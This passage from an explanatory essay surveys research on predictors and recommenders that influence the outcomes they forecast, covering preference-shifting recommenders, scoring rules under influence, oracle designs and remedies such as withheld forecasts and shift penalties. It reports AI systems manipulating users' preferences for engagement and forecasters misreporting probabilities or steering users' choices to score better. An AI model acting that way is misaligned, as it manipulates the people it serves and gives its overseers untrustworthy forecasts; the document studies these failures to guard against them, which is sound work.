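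The team also simulated a news recommender. By design, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users with little interest in what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training led to more drift only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its users' interests.

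*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared training for immediate engagement with reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. The simulated users behaved more predictably around certain preferences, so shifting users toward those preferences raised engagement. The table shows how well the chosen items matched three sets of preferences: those the users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The paper's penalty for shifting preferences works by also rewarding the recommender for choosing items that match the last two sets.

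| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but users were engaging with items they would originally have slightly disliked. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and that real users may respond differently.

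*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a temporary campaign, part of a content moderation effort, changed how users behaved. The recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The experiment shows that a recommender can make a temporary change in behaviour last, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the recommender for causing such a change.

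Other developers want their predictions to have some influence on the outcome. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes Pinterest's rewards for longer-term engagement, including one for when users start using the service for something beyond their established interests. The rewards improved engagement and retention in live tests, and Pinterest has deployed them in several parts of its service.

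### Is a pure predictor safer than an agent?

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safe by building systems that only predict. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset to estimate the probability that a statement is true. No part of the training, including the choice between saved versions of the model, may depend on what the predictions cause once people use them. The predictor could then forecast the effects of its own answers without being rewarded for causing them.

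Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly telling a safety check that a harmful plan is harmless. They prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small, but they don't measure them.

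The data is easy to keep fixed within one training run, but it may already contain the effects of earlier decisions. Krueger and colleagues cite records in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital would endanger these patients if it gave them less care because a model trained on the records predicted lower risk. Bengio and colleagues also allow a later run's dataset to include outcomes observed after deployment. As with the newspaper's retraining, this does not reward influence, but each new forecast can still change the world that the next one describes.

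The ban on feedback is harder to keep. It stops developers from choosing a version of a model because it did best with live users, which is how companies such as Pinterest and Kuaishou judge their recommenders. Even if a developer follows the rule, customers may choose between competing predictors by their live results. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists such economic competition as one way predictors could come to exploit their influence.

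The argument also assumes that the predictor doesn't search for answers with useful effects. Hudson warns that a model might learn to choose predictions by their expected score, or might start exploiting its influence only after deployment, even if all its training data were historical. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a model that maximises the accuracy of one prediction at a time still has an incentive to pick a self-fulfilling answer that makes the outcome nearly certain, though the paper doesn't assume that models will generally maximise accuracy in this way. A house-price regressor has no obvious way to do such a search, so this assumption seems safe for most of the predictors described so far. It is less certain for a large model that reasons at length about how people will react.

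Even if all the premises hold, the argument covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude from it deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents that other developers build around the predictor.

### Can a better score make honesty pay?

Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues ask what happens when they do. If a published forecast of q changes the probability of an event at a rate L, the lowest expected squared error between 0 and 1 satisfies

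q − p = L · (q − ½)

When L is positive, the best-scoring forecast is further from 50% than the true probability is. For example, if p = 0.3 + 0.3q, the correct forecast is 0.43, but the best-scoring forecast is 0.375, which makes the true probability 0.41. With stronger influence, the best-scoring forecast may be 0 or 1, as it is for the factory.

Other scoring rules don't solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule, a forecaster can sometimes score best by reporting something other than the only correct forecast. For events with two outcomes, a rule can make the error as small as its designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the penalties then vary enormously. The rule might penalize a mistake near 67% vastly more than an equal mistake near 50%, so a model trained on it might learn little about probabilities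 near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Changing how the predictor trains is more promising. If each update treats the current probability of the event as fixed, as in the newspaper's retraining, the forecast can converge to a correct one. When several forecasts would come true, the starting forecast determines which one training reaches. In the bank example, retraining leads to 10% from any forecast below 60% and to 90% from any forecast above 60%.

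Someone still has to decide whether that is an acceptable way to choose between a healthy bank and a failing one. Bengio and colleagues would have separate code make the choice, using explicit rules that people can audit. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for choosing. Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead, which is less precise but is fixed by a mathematical rule that leaves nothing to choose. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, the range runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach. If the factory has a 10% chance of closing when nobody publishes a forecast, the answer would be "10% to 25%".

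### Remedies and their costs

Developers can first check whether their predictions influence outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests for this by changing predictions and comparing the outcomes. For example, a developer could publish a closure probability of 0 for some factories and 1 for similar ones. If 10% of the first group and 70% of the second then closed, the difference would indicate that the predictions affect closures. However, this test requires publishing false forecasts.

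*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes removing the reward for influence by withholding a small random share of forecasts and training only on those. Nobody reads the withheld forecasts, so they can't affect the outcome. The predictor learns what would happen without a forecast, which may differ from what happens once people read one. In the paper's simulation, a public forecast of a company's profit changes the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have earned 6, a public forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, and only a forecast of 10.5 would come true. The error fell to zero on withheld forecasts but not on public ones.

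Heitzig objects that such a forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, which is no longer its readers' situation. That may still be the right thing for a warning to describe. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people want forecasts of risks so that they can prevent the events described. City officials deciding whether to build a flood barrier want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

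Withholding forecasts also uses data inefficiently, because the predictor learns only from the withheld ones. If a developer withholds 1% of forecasts, the other 99% aren't used for training. A hospital would also have to keep some warnings from the doctors who could act on them.

Conditional forecasts avoid the need for withholding by predicting what would follow from each possible action. But the predictor can then raise its score by steering the user's choice of action. In an example Hudson takes from earlier work, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports both chances accurately, the user takes the better action and the expected score is −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for the better action, the user takes the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict,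 and the expected score rises to −0.56.

Hudson's remedy is to train at least two predictors and score each by how much it beats the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the user towards a predictable action, because that helps every predictor equally. In a small simulation with eight actions, this kept forecasts accurate for all the actions, while ordinary training made them much less accurate overall. The proof assumes that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities, and the method hasn't been tested on real data. Users also have to list their actions in enough detail, since a forecast can still influence any choice the list doesn't specify.

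Training on one step at a time removes the direct reward for later effects, but this doesn't always work. Krueger and colleagues found that a simple reinforcement learner that should have optimized only for the current reward still favoured future reward in three of five runs. Its successive actions were usually the same, so it attributed the benefits of the previous action to the current one. Carroll's recommender also shifted users' preferences when trained only for immediate engagement, though less than with long-term training.

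A purely short-sighted system also loses useful planning. *MONA* (2025) addresses this for agents by adding a reward for steps that an overseer expects to be useful later. Foresight then comes from the overseer instead of trial and error, so the system is unlikely to learn a good plan whose value the overseer can't see.

Penalties on induced shift allow long-term training but require the developer to say which changes are acceptable. Carroll's penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalty uses random recommendations to estimate how people's tastes would develop naturally, so it can also penalise a recommender for helping someone discover a lasting new interest.

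A developer can't observe preferences directly and has to estimate the shift with a model of users. Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised recommender on such a model and scored it by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. Its estimated score was 1.48, while its true score was −1.83. The estimates still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a developer who relied on the estimated scores would have missed that the unpenalised one was showing people things they would otherwise have disliked.
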